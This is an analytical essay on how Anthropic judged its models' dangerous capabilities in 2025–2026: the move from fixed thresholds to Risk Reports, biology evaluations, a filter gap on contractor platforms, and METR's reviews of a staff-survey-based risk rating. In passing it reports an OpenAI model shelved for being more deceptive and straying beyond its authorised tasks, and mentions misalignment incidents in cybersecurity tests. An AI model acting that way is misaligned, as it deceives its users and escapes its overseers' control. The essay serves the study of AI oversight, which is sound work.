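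The trial provides little evidence about the models of late 2026. A weak effect from one generation of models does not limit the effect of the next, and developers can train away errors in sequences and materials. Users also get better at working with AI. The participants had four hours of training in using it, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, or of what people could do with better tools built around the models.

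Timing makes this problem hard to avoid. The trial ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared the following February, by which time developers had released newer models. A larger trial would have produced a clearer result, but the models it tested would have been even more out of date by publication.

### The grey zone

Karnofsky calls this a "grey zone", in which a company can't make a good case that the risk is low, but nobody can make a broadly compelling case that it is high. In February 2026, more than nine months after the Opus 4 decision, he wrote that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-resourced randomised trial. He expects such grey zones to last a long time. He also thinks it was a mistake to imagine that a single threshold would be crossed early enough to prevent serious risk and with evidence clear enough to persuade governments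 to act.

Karnofsky has a stake in this argument, because he led the revision of Anthropic's policy and used the grey zone to justify making it more flexible. The trial still supports his description of a grey zone, because its interval runs from a small hindrance to more than a doubling, which is too wide to settle whether the models are harmless or dangerous.

A conservative rule is most useful when it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the company can act without waiting for an answer. But nothing brings the precaution to an end. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove the ASL-3 protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold, but showing this would have required the evidence it lacked.

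A summary can also leave out the uncertainty. In the summary of its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic wrote that it judged the model to have the capability in question. Later in the document, it wrote that it was difficult to be fully confident about this, and that it had "conservatively treated" earlier models as having the capability. Someone who read only the summary would have mistaken a conservative bound for a best estimate.

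### The threshold for novel weapons

By then Anthropic had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, covers help with known weapons, and the higher one, CB-2, covers help with new ones. A model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce, world-leading experts whose absence is now the main obstacle, so that a well-funded team would not need to recruit one.

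Anthropic had changed that definition earlier in the year and disclosed the change in its *Risk Report* (2026). The old threshold covered a model that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic concedes that its models may give such attackers significant uplift, but finds that they don't meet the new definition. Its models might therefore have crossed the old threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new definition covers only whether a model replaces scarce experts and leaves out other ways it could contribute to a novel weapon.

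Anthropic asked specialists to plan attacks with help from Mythos 5.1 and to rate that help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, the score for saving an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, the score for rare insights at the level of a world-leading expert. The experts found that the model seldom produced new ideas, was too optimistic about practical obstacles, and made errors that only a knowledgeable user would catch.

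Another exercise is harder to reconcile with the verdict. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. The biologists on two teams were plant disease specialists, and those on the other three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic and the outside group that ran the exercise with it agreed that the generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise.

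The new threshold is about replacing scarce expertise. But the sample was only five teams, the specialists were not among the world's best, and the teams only had to write a plan, whereas the threshold covers the whole process up to the use of a weapon. Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. Three weeks later, it reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5 in that model's *System Card* (2026), partly because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of its weaknesses.

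In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main findings. Teams again had 16 hours, and graders estimated that reproducing their work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In two scenarios, 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. But no team's plan had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how original a minor variation was.

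Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict because a modest improvement is unlikely to have made the difference. But he complains that Anthropic hasn't explained what result would have changed its mind, which was also a common complaint about the 2025 biology tests. The estimated time saved nearly doubled between two models released within two months of each other, and readers can't tell whether saving 30 days, or 100, would have been enough to cross the threshold.

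He also doubts that this method would reveal a step change in advance. He expects someone will eventually find a way around the models' characteristic failures. If a user finds it after a month with the model, testing before release can't detect the danger, because the testers don't know the trick. Comparing each model with its predecessor can also miss a series of modest improvements that add up to a dangerous model, even if each one seems too small to change the verdict. A feasibility score fixed in advance would help with such gradual progress, but not with an undiscovered trick.

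### Is a cautious finding easier to believe?

People tend to trust a statement more when it goes against the speaker's interest. By that reasoning, a developer that calls its model potentially dangerous and accepts the burden of safeguards deserves more trust than one that says its model is safe.

When a developer adopts safeguards, how much outsiders should raise their estimate of the model's danger depends on what the safeguards cost. Suppose outsiders think there is a one-in-five chance that a new model is dangerous. If safeguards are so expensive that a developer adopts them for 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of harmless ones, learning that it has adopted them should raise outsiders' estimate to about 69%. If the safeguards are cheap and already built, the developer might adopt them for 95% of dangerous models and 70% of harmless ones. Adoption should then raise the estimate only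 to about 25%, so outsiders learn little about what the developer knows from cheap precautions, even though these are good for safety.

The ASL-3 protections were a fairly small burden for Anthropic. It had mostly built them already, reported that the classifiers added only moderate computing costs, and could still sell the model to everyone. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 a year later, its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model's safeguards were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

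The precaution did make Fable 5 less useful to some people, who could be switched to a weaker model when they asked about their laboratory results or symptoms. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that reduced such switches on biology questions by about 85% in the company's tests. A company gives up less by taking a precaution it can adjust this much after two months than by cancelling a release.

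Caution can also improve a developer's reputation. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). If the account is accurate, the threat is real, but the announcement also advertised the model's abilities and the company's vigilance.

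The larger problem is that a cautious finding about capability shifts the burden of proof from the developer's tests to its safeguards. A developer that says its model may be dangerous has to show that its classifiers work and are always on, and that nobody can steal the model. It has the same interest in finding these safeguards adequate as it had in a low test score.

The Next Web reports that from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed the classifiers, until April 2026, they did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and exchanged some 133 million messages and replies with the models. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. Outside vendors had vetted these workers, and many of the vendors had no process that could have stopped even the relatively unskilled attackers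 ASL-3 was meant to keep out.

When Anthropic found the gap, it had one of its models search the conversations for harmful biology. The model flagged 1,197 conversations, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or from safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clear misuse. But Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, had rated the risk as very low without considering these platforms. Anthropic has since corrected the rating to low, and it now thinks other such gaps are more likely. It had been conservative about the model's abilities but had relied on a best estimate of its own safeguards, which was too optimistic.

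A developer can also change what counts as adequate protection. Shortly before Anthropic had to meet its ASL-3 security standard, it narrowed the standard to exclude theft by insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that run its models. This exception could cover many employees and any hacker who takes over one of their accounts.

Anthropic gave caution less weight at the higher threshold. It treated uncertainty about CB-1 as a reason to assume that its models had the capability, but it ruled out CB-2 while acknowledging some uncertainty. The evidence may justify the difference, since the experts saw real weaknesses. Anthropic also gave the public versions of these models extra biology safeguards despite ruling out CB-2. But the incentives differed too, because under the policy in force until February 2026, a cautious finding on CB-2 could have meant pausing development.

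## Anthropic's move from fixed thresholds to Risk Reports

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy implied that the company would pause if a model crossed a capability threshold before adequate safeguards were ready. That month, Anthropic removed this implication and promised to publish regular assessments of its overall risk instead. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, argued that the prospect of a pause had been distorting the company's assessment of its models. If he is right, thresholds meant to build trust in Anthropic made its estimates less credible.

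### The old promise and its exceptions

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Each threshold came with a set of safeguards, and if a model reached a threshold before its safeguards were ready, the company would pause until they were. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

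The promise always had an escape clause, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes how it widened. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version of the policy onwards, it could loosen them if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, though it said it would then also press the US government to act. The clause was in a footnote, and many people took the promise as binding. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

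The tests were less fixed than the thresholds. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company stopped specifying its tests in advance in October 2024 because predefined tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious. Instead, it would argue that each model was far enough from the threshold. It also dropped its fixed safety margin because it couldn't confidently predict how much further scaling would add to a model's abilities. That same month, it disclosed that some tests from the policy's first year had lacked basic elicitation, such as repeated attempts or step-by-step reasoning.

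### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic justified the new policy as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic committed to keeping its existing ASL-3 safeguards. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model, which the old policy had required at higher thresholds, became a recommendation for the whole industry.

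Two new kinds of document fill the gap. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that Anthropic doesn't treat as hard commitments. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, covers the company's public models and its riskier internal ones. Anthropic must state in it the overall level of risk and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, approve each report. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors would create much the same risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and appoint some of its directors.

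Critics can point to the timing. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet automate the work of an entry-level researcher, which was one of the old thresholds, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic's new policy dropped that threshold and set a single, much higher one for AI research, which a model would meet if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

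Karnofsky says he began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before the awkward finding. If a model had crossed the old threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risk from misaligned models, but it had already started publishing such analyses voluntarily. Anthropic therefore gained less from removing the threshold than the timing suggests, although it did avoid having to say that a model had crossed it.

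### Karnofsky's account of the pressure

Karnofsky helped the evaluator METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. His account concerns the old policy's upper thresholds, for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme or dramatically speed up AI research. People generally understood these thresholds to require protection against theft by states. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that models would cross the thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have the protection ready in time except by pausing, possibly for years, or by restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

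Announcing that a model had crossed a fixed threshold could have badly damaged Anthropic, and Karnofsky saw little public benefit in it. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to call the safeguards adequate. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

This testimony is valuable because companies rarely admit such things and a system card wouldn't reveal the pressure he describes. It also supports the change he wanted. His assurance about the calls is weaker evidence than his description of the pressure, because he was under that pressure when he judged which calls were reasonable. The German bankers who left their doubts out of borrowers' files may also have thought their estimates were reasonable.

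Karnofsky's remedy was to remove the penalty for an unfavorable assessment. Under the old policy, Anthropic constantly had to argue either that its models were below a threshold or that its safeguards met the standard, because otherwise it would have to pause. A Risk Report only has to describe the current level of risk, "whatever it is". Karnofsky expects honesty to be easier when the answer has no drastic consequence.

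### Testing the argument

The best outside support for this view comes from the German banks, which underestimated defaults only where a low estimate reduced the capital they had to hold. The Basel Committee still kept capital requirements, since an accurate estimate does little to protect depositors if the bank can ignore it.

The main objection to Risk Reports is that if no finding obliges Anthropic to do anything, a candid report may leave its conduct unchanged. Some invented figures illustrate the disagreement. Suppose that under the old policy Anthropic would have acknowledged the danger in 40% of dangerous models, then paused for half of those, or 20% of the total, and used the escape clause for the rest. Under the new policy, suppose it acknowledges the danger in 90% but pauses for only one in five of those, or 18% of the total. The number of pauses hardly changes, but the public learns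 about more than twice as many dangerous models.

Whether that is an improvement depends on what other people do with the information. Williams and Freund doubt they would do much. They think an actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have moved governments, whereas a report in which a company calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies deployment "will not trigger the same reaction". Karnofsky replies that a lone company that paused to raise the alarm would currently look deluded and encourage its rivals. That may be true, but a government that would ignore a pause seems unlikely to act on a report.

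Karnofsky relies on embarrassment to partly replace the old penalty, a halt in training. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with biological weapons. That took many teams with other priorities, and he thinks they cooperated mostly because the company had publicly declared the goal and its leaders supported it. He thinks few of them were responding to the threat of a halt. If so, a public Roadmap could have a similar effect. But the old policy also contained that threat, so the episode can't show how well a public goal works without one. He acknowledges that the new incentive may be weaker, and that a policy flexible enough to let Anthropic do the right thing also lets it do nothing.

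A second way to deal with a biased measurement is to keep the penalty and change who measures, as reformers did with Gujarat's pollution audits. If a company says it felt enormous pressure to find its models safe, that is a good reason to have someone else decide whether they are.

Karnofsky favours outside review and wanted it to begin soon, but he had practical reasons for not requiring it immediately. Anthropic had almost no experience with it. A reviewer with access to secrets could publish an unfair verdict, which the company could hardly rebut without revealing them. Disinterested reviewers are also scarce, because many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and may become major donors to the nonprofits best qualified to do the work. These are reasons to start carefully, but they don't make estimates produced under pressure any more reliable in the meantime.

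Williams and Freund's view of the new policy was rather negative at first but became more positive as they studied it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also value the information about internal models, which no other leading developer was publishing in a structured way. Their remaining objection is that Anthropic is still "grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

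Mowshowitz is less forgiving about the thresholds. He expects any leading developer whose model crosses one in a seemingly harmless way to rewrite it or find a reason to ignore it. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, but wants them to honour a threshold even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because otherwise an advance commitment is worth very little.

Anthropic kept some penalties. If one of its models crosses the new research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match that model, it still promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Commercial pressure also remains, because investors can read Risk Reports too. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company had filed the documents for a public share sale by late October 2026.

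### When an outsider must review a Risk Report

Under version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, Anthropic aims for regular outside review but guarantees it only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is "significantly redacted". A public version is significantly redacted if an outside safety researcher couldn't use it to meaningfully assess whether they agreed with the report's conclusions.

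| Question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Is a model highly capable? | Anthropic; the policy names no separate judge |
| Is the report significantly redacted? | Any one of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust |
| Should a review happen anyway? | Anthropic, or the Trust by requesting one |
| Who reviews? | Anthropic chooses after consulting the board, and the Trust must approve |

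The Trust can declare the redaction condition met without anyone's agreement, so management would find it hard to avoid. At least 200 employees also see the full report and can object if the public version leaves out too much. All staff with regular clearance received the full report until July, when Anthropic narrowed the group to protect sensitive information.

The first condition is a much weaker check, because Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable and has set the threshold close to the point of runaway AI development. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research.

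Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. At twice that pace, developers would make two such years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain. The baseline is the fastest sustained progress seen before AI contributed much to the research.

In July Anthropic also specified that a steady pace of progress doesn't meet the threshold, however much of it is due to AI. If other sources of progress slowed, so that people working without AI would manage only a threefold gain in a year, AI tools might bring the total back to ninefold. AI would then have doubled the pace of research, since a ninefold gain is two successive threefold gains, but no model would have crossed the threshold. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend is more likely to continue than to accelerate.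 That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway progress, but it triggers outside review very late. If the pace of progress really had doubled, as much would happen in the six months allowed between reports as happens in a year now. Karnofsky agrees that the trigger should ideally come earlier and says the company lacked the time to refine it.

The Trust's power to request a review partly makes up for this. The power covers any Risk Report or part of one, whatever the model's capabilities. Anthropic added it in April 2026, two months after the new policy took effect. The review may be private, in which case it would inform the trustees but not the public.

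Reviewers need experience with dangerous-capability evaluations, including how such tests can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and their superiors must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also cannot be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. The policy does not bar close friends, despite Karnofsky's worry about social ties. It does exclude teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, which seems to allow a team that gets most of its income from them.

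A reviewer receives the report, with almost nothing removed, within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The comments should cover the strength of the reasoning, any disagreements, and whether the redactions were justified. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

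### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its second regular Risk Report on 14 August 2026. In it, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. Senior people at the company disagreed about the decision.

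Anthropic also revealed Model 2, an internal system it didn't plan to release, which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Its staff were already using both models heavily. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had become less confident in its assessment of Model 2 because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Anthropic was not slowing development in general.

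Anthropic did provide a benchmark for automated research of the kind that critics had found lacking in earlier system cards. The benchmark tested whether models could find the cause of technical problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, excluding those that an earlier model handled reliably. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos 5 succeeded on 50.3% and Model 2 on 62.8%, and that Anthropic thought a score of about 85% would indicate a model able to replace its research staff. The company also estimated that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. By Anthropic's own assessment, therefore, no model was highly capable and the compulsory review clause did not apply.

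The report offers some support for Karnofsky's prediction of greater candour. Besides the gap in its biological weapons filters, Anthropic disclosed that some contractors had exploited a flaw to use its models, including one of the most capable, outside their assigned work. It also had Mythos 5 search internal messages and documents and criticise a draft of the misalignment section, then published the criticisms. One was that part of the section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of Risk Reports, changed his mind because Anthropic had revealed alarming things that it didn't have to.

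But the test was easy, because a rating of "low" had no downside for Anthropic under the new policy, and it's unclear that it would have had one under the old policy. The company had also made unwelcome admissions before the change, including that it could not rule out dangerous biological capabilities in Claude Opus 4. If Anthropic rated the risk high in a Risk Report shortly before an important launch, that would be far better evidence.

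The ratings also leave plenty of room for judgement. Mowshowitz points out that nobody has strictly defined where "very low" ends and "low" or "medium" begins. He read the same arguments, found them weaker than he had expected, and leaned towards "medium". With a capability threshold, even a badly drawn one, outsiders can at least argue about whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic also completely redacted one incident. According to Mythos 5's critique, it was among the most informative about the models' alignment, and the company could have published an abstract version.

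The Trust had not requested an outside review by the day after publication, and Mowshowitz thought it should at least do so next time. METR did review two sections in the autumn. It had already judged, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), that the February report did not adequately support one of its conclusions.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the first of the autumn reviews, was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed its publication, which is much more control than the policy's formal review process allows. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a reviewer who knows that a company has a veto may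 soften criticism in advance, even if the company never uses it.

METR had better access for the second review, which covered automated research. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted information.

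In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's "early warning threshold". Anthropic had used similar words for the doubling of AI progress, which is also one of the two tests for a highly capable model. If METR meant the same threshold, as seems likely, an outsider with extensive access thought the first condition for compulsory review might have been met, although Anthropic had concluded that it hadn't.

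This is roughly what Karnofsky's argument predicts. The two agreed on the overall level of risk, which triggers nothing by itself, but disagreed about the threshold, which still has consequences. But it is a single case, and a doubling of progress is so hard to measure that two honest teams could easily disagree. Anthropic had revised the definition twice in the preceding four months. Because Anthropic let METR in anyway, the disagreement didn't matter much this time. Under a less willing future management, the company's own judgment about the threshold could keep outsiders away unless the Trust stepped in.

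### Two costly decisions in the autumn

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the following month. The Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* attributed the decision to poor results in alignment tests. The model was reportedly more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. This was one of two decisions that autumn that a developer would not have made if it always chose the answer most convenient for its next launch.

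In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first large-scale stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

Both companies gave up something, though perhaps not much. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and customers don't want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Amodei was also campaigning for laws that would slow every leading developer, and a voluntary delay makes that campaign more credible. Still,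 competition was intense, and a crude account of self-interest would not have predicted either decision.

Neither of them was based on a capability threshold. OpenAI was worried about how its model behaved, and Anthropic cited no test result. They are therefore weak evidence about whether a developer would report an unwelcome capability honestly. An OpenAI decision from the summer is more relevant, because it shows that a developer may still delay a launch when it cannot rule out a capability. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because the company could not rule out critical hacking abilities.

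In February, Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any leading developer would slow down significantly and unilaterally because of a policy like the old one. Anthropic's delay is consistent with this, because no policy required it. Since April, the company's policy has stated explicitly that it may pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. This lets Anthropic act before a model reaches any threshold, but it gives outsiders no way to tell when the company should have paused and didn't.

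## METR's review of a risk conclusion resting on a staff survey

In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research as "very low". This was its best estimate, and it gave no margin of error. The evaluator METR spent about seven weeks that spring checking the estimate. Together, the two organisations published enough to trace it to its main source, a questionnaire that 16 Anthropic employees filled in.

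### Tests the model had outgrown

Anthropic was worried about a model that could do nearly all the work of advancing a field such as robotics, cyberwarfare or AI itself. Such a model might speed up progress enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or a model with dangerous goals might turn the new technology against people. Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 was far from being this capable. The company used AI research as an early proxy for the other fields because it understands AI research best, and compared Opus 4.6 with one of its entry-level researchers.

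Anthropic had automated tests for this comparison, but Opus 4.6 had nearly reached the limit of what they could measure. On one set of research tasks it scored 0.613, just over the 0.6 that Anthropic had chosen as equivalent to an entry-level researcher. On another set it passed the threshold for most tasks. In one of those, which involved speeding up a piece of low-level code, the model made the code 427 times faster with an experimental scaffold (the supporting software that gives a model its tools) and 190 times faster with the standard one. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster.

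Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 software problems, still below the threshold of 22.5. But Anthropic used that test to check for a lower level of ability, so it was little help here. The company also tracked how fast its models were improving and thought, with "low confidence", that the pace had been steady.

That left the survey, on which Anthropic said in the Opus 4.6 system card that its decision primarily rested. Anthropic called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected that models in the near future could well cross it. The Risk Report, later the same month, said only that the threshold was less straightforward to rule out than before.

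### The questionnaire

Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

Eleven people chose it. Three said that replacement was likely with such improvements, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five directly. It had some reason to, because several had given other answers that were hard to square with a yes, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to the system card, all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection.

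The system card gives the first count, 11 against 5. In the Risk Report, Anthropic left it out and wrote that none of the participants believed the model "meets the threshold as defined".

That wasn't accurate. In correspondence with METR, Anthropic disclosed that one of the five had never directly said that the threshold had not been met. Anthropic had counted this person as a no because they were "clearly answering something different". That may well be so, but it means they hadn't answered the question about the threshold. METR proposed saying that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer.

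The staff's comments are more useful than the count. They said the model lacked taste, lost track of large codebases and struggled to revise a plan when it learned something new. Several also thought it had the "raw power" for the job, since it sometimes finished a week's entry-level work in under a day with some guidance. According to the system card, some respondents felt that Opus 4.6 would already meet the threshold with sufficiently powerful scaffolding. So the answer depended a good deal on how much improvement counts as "modest", a word that was in the questionnaire but not in the Risk Report.

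### How the design could tilt the answers

METR graded each fault it found by severity. A significant issue leaves meaningful uncertainty about a claim but doesn't overturn the main conclusion, while a critical issue probably would. METR found no critical issues. The ratings below are for the survey and how Anthropic reported it.

| Feature | How it could mislead | METR's rating |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer covers everything under 50% | Someone who thinks the chance is 45% looks the same as someone who thinks it is 1% | Significant |
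| Staff had to judge AI's effect on their own work | People are bad at this, especially with a model they have hardly used | Significant |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no | The staff look unanimous | Significant (original review) |
| Anthropic followed up only with the five | People may feel pressed to sound reassuring in a conversation | Minor |
| The title and headings referred to ruling out a capability | Staff could see which answer Anthropic expected | Minor |
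| Only 16 people responded | The sample says little about the rest of the staff | Minor |
| The Risk Report omitted "modest" | Staff appear to have ruled out more than they did | Minor (original review) |

The questionnaire's title mentioned ASL-4, the next level of safeguards, so staff knew what was at stake. Its opening line was fairly neutral and described the survey as an input on "ruling out or in" that level. But the heading above the key question said Anthropic wanted to understand the capabilities of an entry-level researcher "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so anyone who read it knew the expected answer before reaching the question.

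METR worried that the follow-up might have put pressure on staff, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations and found no reason in them to suspect strong pressure. Even without pressure, a follow-up can bias the count if it includes only people who gave one of the answers. Suppose that 4 of 16 people think the model meets the threshold and 12 think it doesn't, and that a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the wrong answer. The first count is then six yeses, three of them mistaken. Following up only on the yeses removes those three but misses the one mistaken no, so the final count is three when the true number is four.

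Three is closer to the truth than six, so the follow-up was worth doing, but it couldn't find anyone who had said no by mistake. Anthropic could have found any such people by sending eleven more messages. One participant estimated that the model had raised their productivity by 700%. If that person also ticked "unlikely", their answers were at least as odd as the ones Anthropic asked about.

Anthropic had not decided beforehand how many yes answers would matter. It said it would broadly expect a model over the threshold to get many, from staff in most or all areas of its research. The first count, five out of 16, might have fallen short of that, so the company would have lost little by including it in the Risk Report.

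### What sixteen noes can show

Suppose the survey had been much better than it was, with 16 people drawn at random from the technical staff and a sincere no from each. If a share *p* of all the staff would say yes, the chance of drawing 16 noes is (1 − *p*)¹⁶. That chance falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17.

Anthropic could then have said with 95% confidence that no more than about 17% of its staff would say yes. It would take 59 noes to lower this bound to 5%, and nuclear engineers use the same reasoning when they run a reactor model 59 times. Counting the person who never answered as a yes raises the bound to about 26%. For the first set of answers, which had five yeses, the bound is about 55%.

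These figures are upper limits on the share of people who hold an opinion, not on the chance that the model meets the threshold. If every employee thought there was a 40% chance that the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, all 16 would tick "unlikely" and the limit would still be 17%. With 1,600 such answers, the limit would drop to about 0.2%, but everyone would still put the chance at 40%. Anthropic wanted to show that a risk was very low, but had given its staff no way to say so. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

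The sixteen colleagues' answers were also not independent, because they work with similar tools and hear about each other's results. If few of them had tried the experimental scaffold that more than doubled performance on the coding task, most would have underestimated the model for the same reason, and surveying more colleagues would not have helped.

The participants also weren't a random sample. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users, but this time Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. It argued that heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate. That's reasonable, though Anthropic conceded that people without much experience of a model can't have an informed opinion of it. The participants' median estimate of their own productivity gain was 100%, lower than in the earlier surveys. Some of the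 experience they reported was with pre-final versions of the model.

The surveyed staff all worked for Anthropic, whose model they were judging, and the survey's organisers knew how each person had answered. The stakes were lower than that suggests, because Anthropic was already writing the misalignment analysis that a "yes" answer would have required.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

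METR had a further reason to distrust the answers. In a trial it published in July 2025, 16 experienced open-source programmers worked through 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with AI than without it.

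The programmers used early-2025 tools, so the slowdown is poor evidence about Opus 4.6. Their mistake about it is more relevant, because it persisted through weeks of first-hand experience.

The programmers' mistake, though, was to overestimate how useful AI was. If Anthropic's staff had the same tendency, their doubts about Opus 4.6 are stronger evidence that it fell short. METR concludes only that such answers are poorly calibrated, which seems right because the two groups answered different questions. The programmers were judging work they had just done, while Anthropic's staff had to predict what a model could do with tools that nobody had built yet. The staff's estimates of their own productivity gain from the same model ranged from 30% to 700%, and differences between their jobs can explain only some of that range.

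### METR's verdict

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, both for Opus 4.6 and for the company's less capable models. But it found the evidence in the Risk Report "inadequate to establish this". METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed if it had to rely on that evidence alone.

Some of METR's objections did not concern the survey. Anthropic had not argued explicitly that the danger would appear in AI research before it appeared in fields such as biology or hacking, and it had considered only full automation. AI progress could still speed up enormously if models wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. METR rated both gaps significant and marked itself "uncertain" about whether a model's inability to automate everything is enough to call the risk low.

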